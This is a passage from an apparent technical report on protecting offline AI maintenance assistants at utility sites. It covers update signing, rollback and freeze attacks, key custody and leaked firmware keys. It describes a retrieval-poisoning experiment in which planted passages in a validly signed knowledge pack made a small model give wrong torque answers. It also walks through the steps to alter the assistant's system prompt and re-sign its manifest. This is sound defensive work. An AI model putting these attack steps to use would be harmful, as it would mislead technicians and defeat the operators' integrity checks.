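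Finally, somebody has to review the answers people have already received. Suppose the scan at 08:00 on Tuesday fails on the search index. Two further reads give the same wrong digest, and a comparison shows that one torque figure for a pump has changed from 45 to 54. The change register has no entry for it. Monday's scan succeeded, and the assistant has answered 20 questions since then, three of them about that pump. Head office calls the technicians who asked about the pump and has them check the bolts.

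The review can sensibly start at the last successful scan, but earlier answers may also have been altered if an intruder restored the file before each scan. If staff suspect an attack, they should search all the answers saved since the last external inspection for the wrong figure.

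## Updating machines that are rarely connected

A routine update, like a restore from a backup, can install a release that has a valid signature but is out of date. When a technician brings an update to the pumping station on a USB drive, the station's software has to accept or reject it without contacting anyone.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested how well a Raspberry Pi 5 could do this. The updates were knowledge packs, each a set of documents with a ready-made search index and a signed manifest. The manifest listed a sequence number, an expiry date, the embedding model the pack needed, and the signing key. The device stored the sequence number of its installed pack. Its trust store contained the publisher's current key and an earlier key marked as revoked.

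The device received 11 packs, and two verifiers checked each one. The simple verifier accepted any pack whose digests matched and whose signature came from a key in the trust store. The layered verifier also required a sequence number higher than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future, an unrevoked key and the right embedding model.

### Nine attacks on an update

| Pack | Simple verifier | Layered verifier | Reason for rejection by the layered verifier |
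|---|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted | |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected | Number too low |
| Current pack, issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Number not higher |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected | Past its expiry date |
| Pack for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Incompatible model |
| Signed with the revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | Key revoked |
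| Signed with the revoked key, but listing the current one | Accepted | Rejected | Signature does not fit the listed key |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Key not in the trust store |
| One passage changed | Rejected | Rejected | Digest mismatch |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected | Digest mismatch |
| Poisoned before signing | Accepted | Accepted | |

Installing the older pack would have been a rollback. The reissued pack had the same number as the installed one, and rejecting it prevents anyone from replacing pack 14 with a different pack of the same number. An expired pack can have a higher number than the installed one, so the verifier must also check the date. The pack for another embedding model could have made the search fail or return unrelated passages, even though the pack was genuine.

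Two packs were signed with the revoked key, which in a real attack might be a stolen one. The simple verifier accepted both because the key was still in the trust store and it ignored the key's revocation mark. If the operator had deleted the key, an ordinary signature check would have rejected both packs, and the simple verifier would have accepted four attacks instead of six. Both verifiers rejected the packs with an unknown signer, a changed passage or a mismatched index.

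The layered verifier originally had a flaw. It accepted a signature from any key in the trust store, then checked whether the key listed in the manifest was revoked. Someone with the revoked key could sign a pack with it, list the current key in the manifest, and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake during a review, made the verifier check the signature using only the listed key, and repeated all the tests. A pack that correctly listed the revoked key would not have exposed the flaw, so a verifier needs to be tested with both kinds of pack.

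The extra checks took almost no time because they only compare a few values in the manifest. The median was 4.55 milliseconds for the layered verifier and 4.53 for the simple one. The extra checks would add just as little to the much longer check of a complete release. Computing the embeddings for the pack's 950 passages took the device 28.8 minutes, which is a good reason to build the index at head office.

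The experiment has several limits. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis both chose the attacks and wrote the verifier, so the fact that it rejected all nine shows that each check works, but not that the checks cover every possible attack. They simulated the air gap by cutting the software off from the network, which does not test removable media, insiders or covert channels. They also created the signing key on the device, where no real publisher should keep it. Their employer has a commercial interest in the field.

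They also list assumptions they did not test: nobody resets the stored sequence number, the device authenticates changes to its trust store, and it installs exactly the bytes it verified. They further assume that a power cut during installation does not leave the new pack in place with the old number.

### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

For the last pack in the table, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis picked 30 questions that a model with three billion weights had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages, gave the pack a higher number and signed it with the current key.

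Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15, and gave some other answer to one. The technician at the pumping station would have got wrong information roughly half the time and no answer otherwise.

Two further checks on the device made little difference. The first withheld an answer if the retrieved passages scored below 0.50 for similarity to the question. The planted passages repeated the question, so they averaged 0.80, compared with 0.60 for genuine passages on ordinary questions. The second checked whether the retrieved passages supported the answer. They usually did, because the attacker had written them to support it, and successful attacks fell only from 14 to 13.

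In this heavy attack, the planted passages added almost 16% to the pack and filled an average of 2.9 of the three places in the search results. The experiment does not show how few passages would be enough for an attack to succeed. Someone at head office who compared the new pack with the previous one before signing would have seen 150 unexplained additions, but a single altered figure in a long manual is much easier to miss.

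### How The Update Framework divides the signing

The utility can borrow its update rules from The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification that grew out of research on security flaws in Linux package managers. TUF limits the damage when someone steals a key or takes over the server that distributes updates. It divides signing among four required roles.

| Role | What its keys sign | Use at the pumping station |
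|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Updates the trust store |
| Targets | The size and digest of each file | Serves as the release manifest |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets files | Shows which manifests belong together |
| Timestamp | The version number of the newest snapshot | Shows what was newest when head office prepared the drive |

Each role can have several keys and a threshold, which is the number of them that must sign. With three keys and a threshold of two, a thief needs two keys, and the utility can still sign if it loses one. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least two is

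3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they are not if all three keys are in the same safe. The verifier also has to count each key only once, or a thief could reach the threshold by signing twice with the same key.

#### Replacing keys on a machine that missed several changes

When the utility replaces a key, it signs a new root file. If the station's trust store is at version 3 and head office has since changed keys twice, the drive has to contain versions 4 and 5. Each needs enough signatures from the previous version's keys and enough from its own. In the specification's example, version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 a threshold of three, so version 2 needs at least two signatures from version 1's keys and three from its own.

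The station ignores the expiry dates of the root files in between and checks only the date of the last one, so it can catch up after years offline. A site with an ageing Sigstore root cannot do this without a new copy from a trusted source. But if head office leaves version 4 off the drive, the station cannot verify version 5. Root files are small, so the simplest policy is to put all of them on every drive.

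This method fails if someone steals enough root keys to reach the threshold. The utility would then have to replace the keys by another route, and according to TUF, the safest assumption is that the attackers have already taken over the affected machines.

#### Snapshot and timestamp files on a USB drive

The snapshot role lists the versions that belong together, which matters when different people sign different parts of a release. Without a snapshot, if one team signs the model and another signs the manuals, an intruder could combine a new model with old manuals, and both signatures would be valid. If the utility uses a single manifest for the whole release, it gets the same protection without a snapshot.

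The timestamp role guards against a freeze. On a connected system, a server automatically signs a new timestamp file at short intervals. If a machine finds that the timestamp has expired, it stops the update and reports that somebody may be withholding newer files. A timestamp valid for one day would expire on the way to the pumping station, so the utility would need to sign one for each visit and make it valid for, say, two weeks.

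The station should update its root file from the drive before it checks anything else, as TUF clients do. The drive might contain both a new root file that revokes a stolen key and a release signed with that key. If the station checks the release first, it will accept that release.

Using an existing TUF library is safer than writing these checks from scratch, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's mistake suggests. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a specification for distributing software tools, uses TUF for signatures, root rotation, expiry and rollback protection, and adds only its own fields. The utility could add its release details similarly.

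### Sequence numbers on a machine that has fallen behind

*A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) sets out what an update manifest for small connected devices should contain. It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard. It requires a sequence number that only goes up, and a device must reject any manifest with a lower number than the one it has stored. An expiry date is optional. The IETF draft *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (2024) turns the model into a file format whose commands can check conditions and carry out steps such as copying or unpacking a file.

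A sequence number protects a machine only against releases older than the one it runs. Suppose the utility also has a remote reservoir station that a technician visits every 180 days. The station runs release 12, the current release is 15, and release 13 had a faulty chat template. If someone brings a drive with release 13, the station will install it, because the signature is valid and 13 is higher than 12.

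Moran and colleagues describe this attack on devices that have been offline for a long time, and suggest two remedies. If the attacker has tampered with the delivery, the device can display the expiry date and ask the user to confirm, because people usually know what day it is. If the user is the attacker, the device needs confirmation from an outside service. To apply the first remedy at the reservoir, the screen could show the release number and signing date for the technician to compare with a printed work order.

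#### Going back after a bad update

Sometimes the utility needs to return to an older release, for example if release 15 makes the assistant too slow and release 14 worked well. The station will refuse release 14 because its number is too low. Moran and colleagues solve this by separating the sequence number from the software version. Head office puts the files of release 14 in a new manifest numbered 16 and signs it. The station accepts it as an update, and an intruder who has an old copy of release 14 still can't install it.

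This requires a new signature, which the technician can't produce on site. The station will need new signatures less often if it installs each release next to the old one and raises the stored number only after the new release passes its tests. If release 15 fails, the station continues with release 14. Keeping two copies of the model takes another 4.7 gigabytes.

If a fault appears only after a week of use, the stored number is already 15. For such cases, the technician could carry a reserve manifest, signed in advance, that pairs the files of release 14 with the number 16. But anyone who gets hold of this manifest can move a station back to release 14, so the utility should prepare one only if release 14 has no known security faults. The next new release then has to be number 17, even if no station used the reserve manifest.

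The number can also go too high. Somebody who steals a signing key could issue a release with the number 999,999, and the station would refuse every genuine update as too old. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. A TUF client recovers by deleting its stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root file replaces the keys for those roles, so the numbers can restart from a lower value. The utility needs a similar rule for its own sequence numbers, and only the root keys should be able to trigger it.

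### What works without a network or a trusted clock

| Protection | Without a network | Without a trusted clock as well |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, thresholds and digests | Work | Work |
| Compatibility check | Works | Works |
| Sequence number | Rejects releases older than the installed one | No change |
| Snapshot | Detects manifests that do not belong together | No change |
| Root rotation | Works if the drive contains every root file | Works, but may accept an outdated final version |
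| Revocation | Takes effect when the list arrives | No change |
| Timestamp and expiry dates | Limit how long an old release can pass as current | Fail |

A machine without a network can still keep time accurately enough to check expiry dates, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a few minutes in 180 days. The greater risks are that the battery goes flat or that someone changes the time. An intruder can set the clock back to make expired releases valid again, or set it forward so that the current release expires and the assistant stops.

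The signed files limit how far back someone can set a station's clock. The sample release was approved on 5 October 2026, so a station that has installed it can reject any earlier date. However, someone can still keep the clock at 5 October indefinitely. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reach the same conclusion about sequence numbers, which keep out older packs but cannot show that somebody is withholding newer ones. TUF's specification lists incorrect clocks as an open question.

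A technician with a telephone can confirm that an update is current without relying on a clock. The station displays a random code, and the technician reads it to head office. Head office signs the code together with the numbers of the newest release and the newest revocation list. The technician types in the reply, and the station checks the signature. As with the handheld device, the random code prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. A common type of signature is about 100 characters long, which is tedious to type but feasible twice a year.

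### A key revoked between visits

Suppose a technician visits the reservoir on day 0. On day 10, the utility discovers that someone has stolen a signing key, and head office revokes it the same day. The machine at the reservoir doesn't receive the revocation until the next visit on day 180, so it will accept releases signed with the stolen key for another 170 days. If the discovery is equally likely on any day between visits, this period averages 90 days.

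The delay before a machine receives a key revocation can exceed the 180 days between visits if head office prepares the update drive in advance. If staff prepare the drive on day 173, a week before the visit, and revoke the key on day 174, the drive that arrives on day 180 won't include the revocation. The next drive arrives on day 360, 186 days after the revocation. The technician can avoid this by calling head office on the morning of the visit and asking for the number of the newest revocation list.

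During this period the thief still has to get a malicious release to the reservoir, for example on a swapped drive or with the help of somebody on site. Requiring two keys to sign each release would make one stolen key useless for this. The utility can also send the revocation separately by letter. A signed revocation is short enough to fit in a printed QR code, which anyone who works near the reservoir could hold up to a scanner. Somebody could intercept the letter, but a forged one would fail the station's signature check.

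### Choosing an expiry date

An expiry date limits how long a freeze can last, but it also stops the assistant if the next visit comes too late. The table shows this for the reservoir, assuming that the assistant refuses to run an expired release and that head office signs each release on the day of the visit.

| Release expires after | With a visit every 180 days | If somebody withholds every update |
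|---|---|---|
| 90 days | The assistant is off for half the year | The old release stops on day 90 |
| 240 days | The assistant keeps running, even if a visit is up to 60 days late | The old release stops on day 240 |
| 730 days | The assistant keeps running | The old release runs for two years, through four visits |

A 90-day limit would be reasonable for a machine with a weekly connection, but at the reservoir it causes more disruption than most attackers would. With a two-year limit, the machine could keep running with a fault for most of two years after the utility had corrected it. The best compromise is a limit slightly longer than the interval between visits, with enough margin for late visits and the time between signing and installation.

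Two dates work better than one. Under TUF, an expired file stops an update, but TUF leaves the next step to the application, so the utility can give each release an install-by date, perhaps 30 days after signing, and a run-until date 240 days after signing. If release 13 is 200 days old, the reservoir station will not install it, but a station already running it can continue. Both dates depend on the station's clock being correct, so the telephone check is still useful.

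The right response to a passed run-until date depends on what the model is used for. For a maintenance assistant, it might be enough to show a warning with every answer for the first few weeks and then switch the assistant off. Moran and colleagues also advise against putting an expiry date on the last release a device will receive. If the utility closes the project but leaves the assistant at the reservoir, an expiry date would switch it off when nobody is left to sign a replacement.

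### What happened when Microsoft's certificates expired

The largest recent test of expiry dates on rarely updated machines came in 2026, when Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates expired. The dates in the table come from Microsoft (2025).

| Certificate from 2011 | Expired | What Microsoft signs with it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the firmware's lists of accepted and rejected software | One certificate from 2023 |
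| UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' boot loaders, and start-up code on expansion cards | Separate certificates for loaders and cards |
| Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader | One certificate from 2023 |

Machines without the new certificates kept working. Microsoft had predicted in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (February 2026) that they would start normally and continue to receive ordinary Windows updates. In late October, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reported that all the 2011 certificates had expired and that machines without the replacements were still starting. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) also says that expiry does not prevent Windows from booting. The last two sources are from minor outlets, but they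 agree with how PC firmware generally works, which is to check whether a boot loader's signature leads to an accepted certificate and ignore the certificate's expiry date.

According to Microsoft, however, these machines can no longer receive new versions of the Windows boot manager, additions to the list of rejected software, or fixes for newly discovered faults in the early stages of start-up. If researchers find a fault in a signed boot loader next year, a PC without the new certificates will go on accepting that loader even after updated PCs reject it.

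#### Consequences for an offline station

The pumping station's PC runs Linux, and its first loader may have a signature that depends on the expired UEFI CA. The PC will still start with that loader. But if a technician installs a newer loader that Microsoft has signed only under a 2023 certificate, and the PC doesn't have that certificate, it will reject the loader and won't start. Microsoft warns, in a notice reproduced by the IT company itelio, that unprepared machines will not trust third-party software signed with the new certificates. According to the notice, Windows updates the certificates on machines that run both Windows and Linux. At a station that runs only Linux, the utility has to update them.

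The technician should therefore add the new certificates, restart the PC, and only then install the new loader. Some PCs need a firmware update before they can accept the certificates, and Microsoft notes that manufacturers may offer one only while they still support the machine. Industrial PCs often stay in use after support ends, so the utility should collect the files before then.

Changing the certificates also carries some risk. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) cites a discussion in which an administrator said that, of about 2,800 updated devices, roughly 30 had prompted for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. Microsoft replied that this is not expected and is usually caused by the device's firmware or a custom choice of TPM registers. An office can manage this on about 1% of its machines, but a technician who reached the reservoir without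 the recovery key would have wasted the trip.

According to Windows Latest, Microsoft confirmed that machines that have been offline for months will receive the 2023 certificates the first time they reconnect to Windows Update, with no cut-off date. However, WindowsForum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) reports that supported machines may lose access to Windows Update unless they install certain updates by 17 May or 19 June 2027. If a Windows machine stays offline past its deadline, someone might have to install both those updates and the 2023 certificates by hand.

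A utility that has replaced Microsoft's certificates with its own is not affected by the change if it signs its own boot loaders, and it can even benefit. The 2011 certificate covered both boot loaders and the start-up code on graphics and network cards, so a PC that accepted such a card also accepted every Linux loader that Microsoft had signed. The 2023 certificate for cards is separate, so the utility can accept newer cards without accepting those loaders.

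### The transfer station and the USB drive

Many organisations with isolated machines have a transfer station, a computer that scans incoming files and copies them to the drives that go out to the sites. Every update passes through it, so it is a good target for an attack. An intruder who controls the station can't forge a release, because the signing keys are elsewhere, but can still attack in other ways.

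| What the intruder does | What happens at the site |
|---|---|
| Alters the new release | The signature or digest check fails |
| Substitutes a release older than the installed one | The sequence number is too low |
| Substitutes one that is newer than the installed one but out of date | The station accepts it, unless the install-by date has passed or the technician notices the number |
| Makes the drive unreadable | The site keeps its old release, and the drive looks faulty |
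| Adds malware that attacks the software that reads the drive | The malware may run before any signature check |

Withholding an update is the easiest of these attacks to overlook. A technician who finds an unreadable drive will probably blame the drive and try again in six months. Head office should treat every failed update as a possible attack and send a second drive prepared on a different computer. The handheld device also helps by showing which release the site is running. Its list of expected releases should arrive by a different route from the updates, or an intruder at the transfer station could alter both.

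Malware that attacks the reading software is more serious, because the operating system has to interpret the drive's file system before it can find the manifest. A fault in the code that does this could give an intruder control of the machine without a valid signature. The utility can reduce the risk by turning off automatic file opening, refusing USB devices that present themselves as keyboards or network adapters, and putting only one package on each drive. The manifest should list each file's size so the station can stop copying any file that exceeds it.

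The offline station should copy the package to its own disk, then verify and install that copy. A USB drive has its own small processor, so a manipulated drive could deliver the genuine file on the first read and a different one on the second. For the same reason, Moran and colleagues require that nobody can change the manifest between its verification and its use. A successful scan at the transfer station does not replace this check, because the files could change on the way.

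Staff need to build and sign the release on a computer other than the transfer station. Moran and colleagues point out that anyone who can alter an update before signing has as much power as its author. With this separation, a compromised transfer station can delay or replace an update, but it can't put the utility's signature on a malicious one.

Technicians often bring logs back on the same drive that carried the update. If a station is compromised, that drive could infect the transfer station and, through it, every other site. Using separate drives for each direction blocks the most direct route for infection. Head office should read the returning drives on a computer that never prepares outgoing ones.

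## Keeping the keys: what fails when they are on the machine

The utility signs releases on a different computer, so an intruder at the transfer station can't forge one. That protection disappears if a copy of the signing key is kept at the pumping station. People put one there for convenience, for instance to let a station manager correct a prompt without waiting three months for the next visit, or to let an installation script sign whatever it has just installed.

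An offline station may depend on five kinds of key.

| Key | Who needs it | Where it should be | What a thief can do | What happens if someone replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private signing key | The people who approve releases | In separate hardware at head office | Sign a release that every station accepts | Stations reject the next genuine release |
| Public verification key | Every station | In the verified system image | Nothing, since it is public | The station accepts the intruder's releases |
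| Shared secret for authentication codes | Everyone who creates or checks a code | In hardware that software cannot read | Create valid codes as well as check them | The station accepts the intruder's codes |
| Disk or model decryption key | The station, at every start | In the TPM, with a recovery copy at head office | Read the disk, and edit it on another computer | The station cannot read its release |
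| Attestation key | The station's TPM | Only inside that TPM | Forge a statement that the station is clean | The technician's handheld rejects the statement |

The utility could publish its public key without harm, but it must protect the copy in the trust store from changes as carefully as it protects the private key from theft.

### Signing an altered prompt at the station

Suppose the station does have a copy of the private signing key. Someone with administrator rights wants the assistant to stop taking its torque figures only from the manuals. They need five steps:

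1. They delete that rule from *prompt/system.txt*.
2. They compute the file's new digest, which changes from 51f0ab38 to, say, 8d03e6f1.
3. They write the new digest into the manifest.
4. They sign the manifest with the local key.
5. They restart the assistant.

The checking program finds a valid signature from a key in the trust store, and every digest matches. The version number is still 14, and the expiry date hasn't passed. The log looks the same as it would after a genuine start.

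Hiding the key on the machine doesn't help much. An administrator can read any ordinary file, and if the key is protected by a password, they can record the password when the manager next types it. Moving the key into the station's TPM prevents copying, but the administrator can still use the TPM to sign the altered manifest.

A shared secret fails for a more basic reason, which is that the station needs the secret to check a manifest. A message authentication code is a short value computed from a message and a secret key, and the station checks it by computing it again. Any program that can read the key can therefore compute a valid code for any manifest. If all the utility's stations share one key, an intruder at one of them can forge releases for the rest. These codes are faster to check than signatures, but a station checks only one manifest each time it starts, so the utility would save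 a few milliseconds per start at most.

Matrosov and Pagani, of the firmware security company Binarly, describe such a case in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025). Google's researchers found that AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the instructions built into the processor, using an example key printed in a NIST publication on authentication codes. Someone with administrator rights could forge an update that the processor would accept. A shared secret is safer when it differs for every device and only dedicated hardware can read it, as in the SILK guard circuit.

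### Replacing only the public key

The utility can lose control of the station even if its private key stays safe at head office. As with the toy release of three files, an administrator can add their own public key to the trust store and sign the altered manifest with the matching private key. All the start-up checks then pass again.

If the intruder has removed the utility's key, the station will reject the next genuine update, and the technician will probably notice. If the intruder has added a key and kept the old one, genuine updates will still install normally. The next update would overwrite the altered prompt, but the added key would remain in the trust store, where the intruder could use it later.

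| | Local signing key | Shared secret | Key added to the trust store |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruder needs | Permission to use the key | Permission to read the secret | Permission to write to the trust store |
| Start-up checks | All pass | All pass | All pass |
| Next genuine update | Installs | Installs | Installs |
| What reveals the change | The manifest differs from head office's copy | The manifest differs from head office's copy | The manifest and the trust store both differ |

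Comparing against something outside the station reveals all three attacks. The handheld device holds the expected digest for the release 14 manifest, and an altered manifest has a different digest, whoever signed it. This works as long as the checking program that recorded the digest is genuine. Putting the trust store in the verified system image also stops the third attack at the station, because the kernel won't read an altered block.

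### Comparing the remedies

A hardware security module stores a private key and signs with it, but never releases the key. At head office, it prevents someone who breaks into the signing computer from stealing the key. They could still send the module a malicious manifest to sign while they have access. The utility can reduce this risk by connecting the module only to sign a release and having a second person compare the digest on a separate screen.

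Requiring several signers, as The Update Framework allows, means that no single person or module can approve a release. Each signer should have a separate key. It is also possible to split one key into shares, as *EigenAI* (2026) does with the key that decrypts requests to its service. A simple version hides the secret in the equation of a line. If the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, one person gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, while a single point could belong to a line with any starting value. (Real systems do the same arithmetic with very large whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.)

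Splitting a key works better for decryption than for signing. In *EigenAI*, one isolated machine combines the shares in memory, decrypts the data and then erases the key. A signing key reassembled this way would briefly be whole on one machine, where an intruder could copy it. Separate signing keys never have to be on the same computer.

Manufacturers can also burn a key, or its digest, into fuses in a chip. Software can't change a fused value, so this prevents the trust-store attack at that link in the chain. The owner can't change it either, which is a problem if the matching private key leaks.

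TPM sealing withholds the disk key from an altered kernel. It is a good way to protect the disk from a thief, but it doesn't make a local signing key safe, because an administrator can read the decrypted files once the approved system is running.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis assume that nobody resets the stored sequence number. A monotonic counter, a number in the TPM that can only go up, removes the need for that assumption. If the station keeps the number of its newest release in such a counter, an administrator can't lower it to install an old release. The administrator can still raise it, which is a fast-forward attack, and head office would then have to issue a higher number.

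#### Sites that have to edit their own prompts

Some sites need to change files without waiting for head office to sign them. Suppose the utility also has a treatment works whose staff adjust the assistant's prompt every week as the equipment changes. Giving them the release key would let them sign anything. Head office can instead create a separate key for that site and include a signed rule in the release that allows the key to sign *prompt/local.txt*, at that site only, until the release expires. The checking program rejects the site key's signature on any other file.

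The private key should be kept on a smart card held by a supervisor who is not the machine's administrator. The supervisor should do the signing on a different computer, because an intruder on the assistant's machine could display one text and send another to the card to be signed. Someone who steals the card and its PIN can change the local prompt and so cause bad answers, but can't alter the moderation thresholds or affect another site.

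#### What a lost key costs

Stronger protection usually makes it harder to recover when a key is lost, meaning that nobody has it any more.

| Remedy | What an administrator at the station can still do | If the key or device is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware module at head office | Replace the public key, if the trust store is writable | No new releases until staff restore a backup |
| Several required signers | The same | Signing continues while enough signers remain |
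| Key digest in fuses | Nothing at that link | No new signed firmware for those boards |
| TPM sealing | Read the data while the approved system runs | The disk is unreadable without a recovery key |
| Monotonic counter | Raise the number and block updates | A replacement TPM has no record of earlier releases |
| Site key on a smart card | Alter other parts, if nothing else protects them | No local prompt changes until the site gets a new card |

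Losing the module causes the most work if it has no backup and the stations trust no other key, because someone then has to visit every station and replace the trust store by hand. At half a day per station, a hundred stations would take 50 working days. A second module in another building avoids this, but a thief could target it too, so it needs the same protection as the first.

Losing a TPM, usually because someone has replaced the mainboard, is less serious. Head office also has almost everything the station holds, so staff can reinstall the release on a new disk, register the new attestation key and set the counter to the current release number. They lose the local logs unless they have the recovery key.

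### Test keys in shipped firmware

The best-documented failure to protect keys concerns Secure Boot's platform key. This key controls who may change the other Secure Boot keys and, through them, the lists of accepted and rejected software. Firmware suppliers give computer makers a sample platform key for testing and expect them to replace it, but many didn't.

Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024 under the name PKfail. In a collection of tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade, more than 10% had an untrusted platform key, as did 8% of those from the most recent four years. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024. Binarly found 22 such keys, shared between unrelated manufacturers, and listed almost 900 affected devices. Many of the keys had names containing "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP".

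The private half of one key was in a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone who has the key can add their own certificate to the accepted list on an affected machine and start their own boot loader, while Secure Boot still reports that it is on. This is the trust-store attack one level below the operating system, so everything the utility built on top of the firmware depends on the leaked key.

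*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images people had uploaded to Binarly's free checking service, or 7.8%, contained an untrusted key. Pagani's figure of 8.5% is the ratio of affected images to the 9,304 safe ones. The key from the public repository was the most common, appearing in 230 images. The affected machines included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The sample could be skewed because people who upload firmware may already suspect a problem, but the affected share is close to that in Binarly's own collection. Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw now affects 972 devices and 791 firmware* reports a rise from 513 affected models to 972, although Binarly's first list was already longer than 513.

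According to *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, firmware only checks signatures against its own list of keys. Nothing stops a manufacturer from shipping a test key, even one whose name warns against using it. AMI, which created many of the test keys, replied that they were for development, not production. Phoenix, another firmware supplier, said that every independent supplier had at some point had a customer who failed to replace test keys.

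Matrosov and Pagani wrote in May 2025 that they had found no affected devices among those released that year. But an industrial PC bought in 2022 may still have a test key, and the utility should check for one before installing the PC. Searching key names for the two warning phrases finds most test keys but not all. Four of the uploaded images had a key called "Phoenix PK Example", which contains neither phrase.

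### Leaked vendor keys and what an offline site can revoke

Manufacturers have also lost genuine production keys. On many Intel machines, a feature called Boot Guard makes the processor verify the firmware before it starts, using a key whose digest is in the machine's fuses. Matrosov and Pagani list three leaks of the private keys:

| Date | Source of the leak | Boot Guard keys | Affected products they found |
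|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A public code repository with Lenovo-related firmware | 5 | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel (one further leaked key included) |
| April 2023 | A ransomware attack on MSI | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
| Early 2025 | A firmware update package for Clevo devices | 2 | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

The MSI archive also contained 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products. In the Clevo case, the private keys were inside an update package, so nobody had to break in to get them.

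Devices released in 2025 still used keys from the earlier leaks. Matrosov and Pagani explain that the fused digest is hard to change once the manufacturer has set it, and Binarly (2025) told a security conference that it can't be changed at all. This stops an intruder from replacing the key, but it also prevents the manufacturer from withdrawing it.

What the pumping station could do about a leaked key therefore depends on where the public half is.

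| Leaked key | What the technician can do without a network |
|---|---|
| The utility's release key | Install a root file that revokes it |
| Secure Boot platform key | Install a firmware update, or enter a new key |
| Key for a boot loader | Add the key's certificate to the firmware's rejected list |
| Manufacturer's key for firmware updates | Install firmware that no longer accepts it, if the manufacturer offers any |
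| Boot Guard key | Replace the mainboard |

Each of these has to wait until someone visits the machine. Old machines may also have no updates available. In the CERT/CC notice, Intel said it no longer supported the products listed. Another way to replace a test platform key is to use a tool from Microsoft and its partners, which the notice links to. The utility can also enter its own platform key when it installs its own Secure Boot certificates.

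A revocation list brought by hand may itself be incomplete. Matrosov and Pagani found that the list of rejected software on the UEFI Forum's website lacked some entries that were in Microsoft's version. Manufacturers that used the Forum's list left their devices open to a publicly known Secure Boot bypass for more than six months. Staff who prepare the drive should compare both lists, since the station cannot detect missing entries.

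The number of keys affects how much work a leak causes. Between 2021 and 2024, Lenovo's firmware contained 154 different platform keys and Acer's contained six. Fewer keys are easier to guard, but each leak affects more machines. The utility is better off with a few well-guarded release keys, because it signs the same release for every station. Attestation and disk keys should differ for every machine. The TPM creates and stores them, so having a hundred takes little more work than having one.

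### What someone with the hardware can extract

Several of these remedies rely on hardware to keep a key from the person who has the machine. In October 2025, researchers showed that defeating this protection on current servers cost much less than many people had assumed. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work, which concerns trusted execution environments. In these, a server processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even an administrator can't read it.

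Researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always produces the same output for the same data at the same address, so they could recover secret keys from patterns in the traffic. The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

The team extracted attestation keys, which are used to prove that hardware is genuine, from fully updated Intel servers. With such a key, they could sign a false statement on any computer, and a verifier would accept it as coming from a genuine protected machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors while running the workload without any protection. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

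According to The Hacker News (2025), the findings came only weeks after two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on servers with an older type of memory.

Neither AMD nor Intel is going to fix this on existing machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because its technology isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope and can't change the memory encryption on current processors with an update.

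The companies' position is consistent with their documentation, which assumes that the server is in a guarded data centre. That limit matters a great deal to the many customers who bought the technology so that they would not have to trust whoever runs the server. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, estimates that an attacker needs 15 minutes with the machine and concludes that the data centre's guards are the only remaining barrier. Most pumping stations have no guards, only a lock and perhaps a door alarm.

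The station's small PC doesn't contain these server processors, and the attacks didn't target TPMs. The result still matters when choosing which attestation keys a verifier should accept. If it accepts any genuine Intel server, one extracted key is enough to impersonate all of them. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors in places known to be secure. The utility's handheld already does something similar, because head office registers each station's attestation key before installation. A key taken from another machine is useless against it, but a key taken from the station itself would still work.

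### Releasing keys only to machines that pass a check

If the model is encrypted, a key server can use attestation to withhold the decryption key from any machine that doesn't prove it is running approved software. The Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an open specification for this. It is meant for developers who want to let customers run a confidential model on their own hardware but not copy it.

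The developer and the party that operates the key server both sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved software. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The customer's machine asks the key server for a random code that works only once.
2. Its hardware signs a statement containing the code, a digest of the running software, and a public key created for this exchange.
3. The key server checks the signature, the certificates, the code and any revocations, and looks for the software's digest in the manifest.
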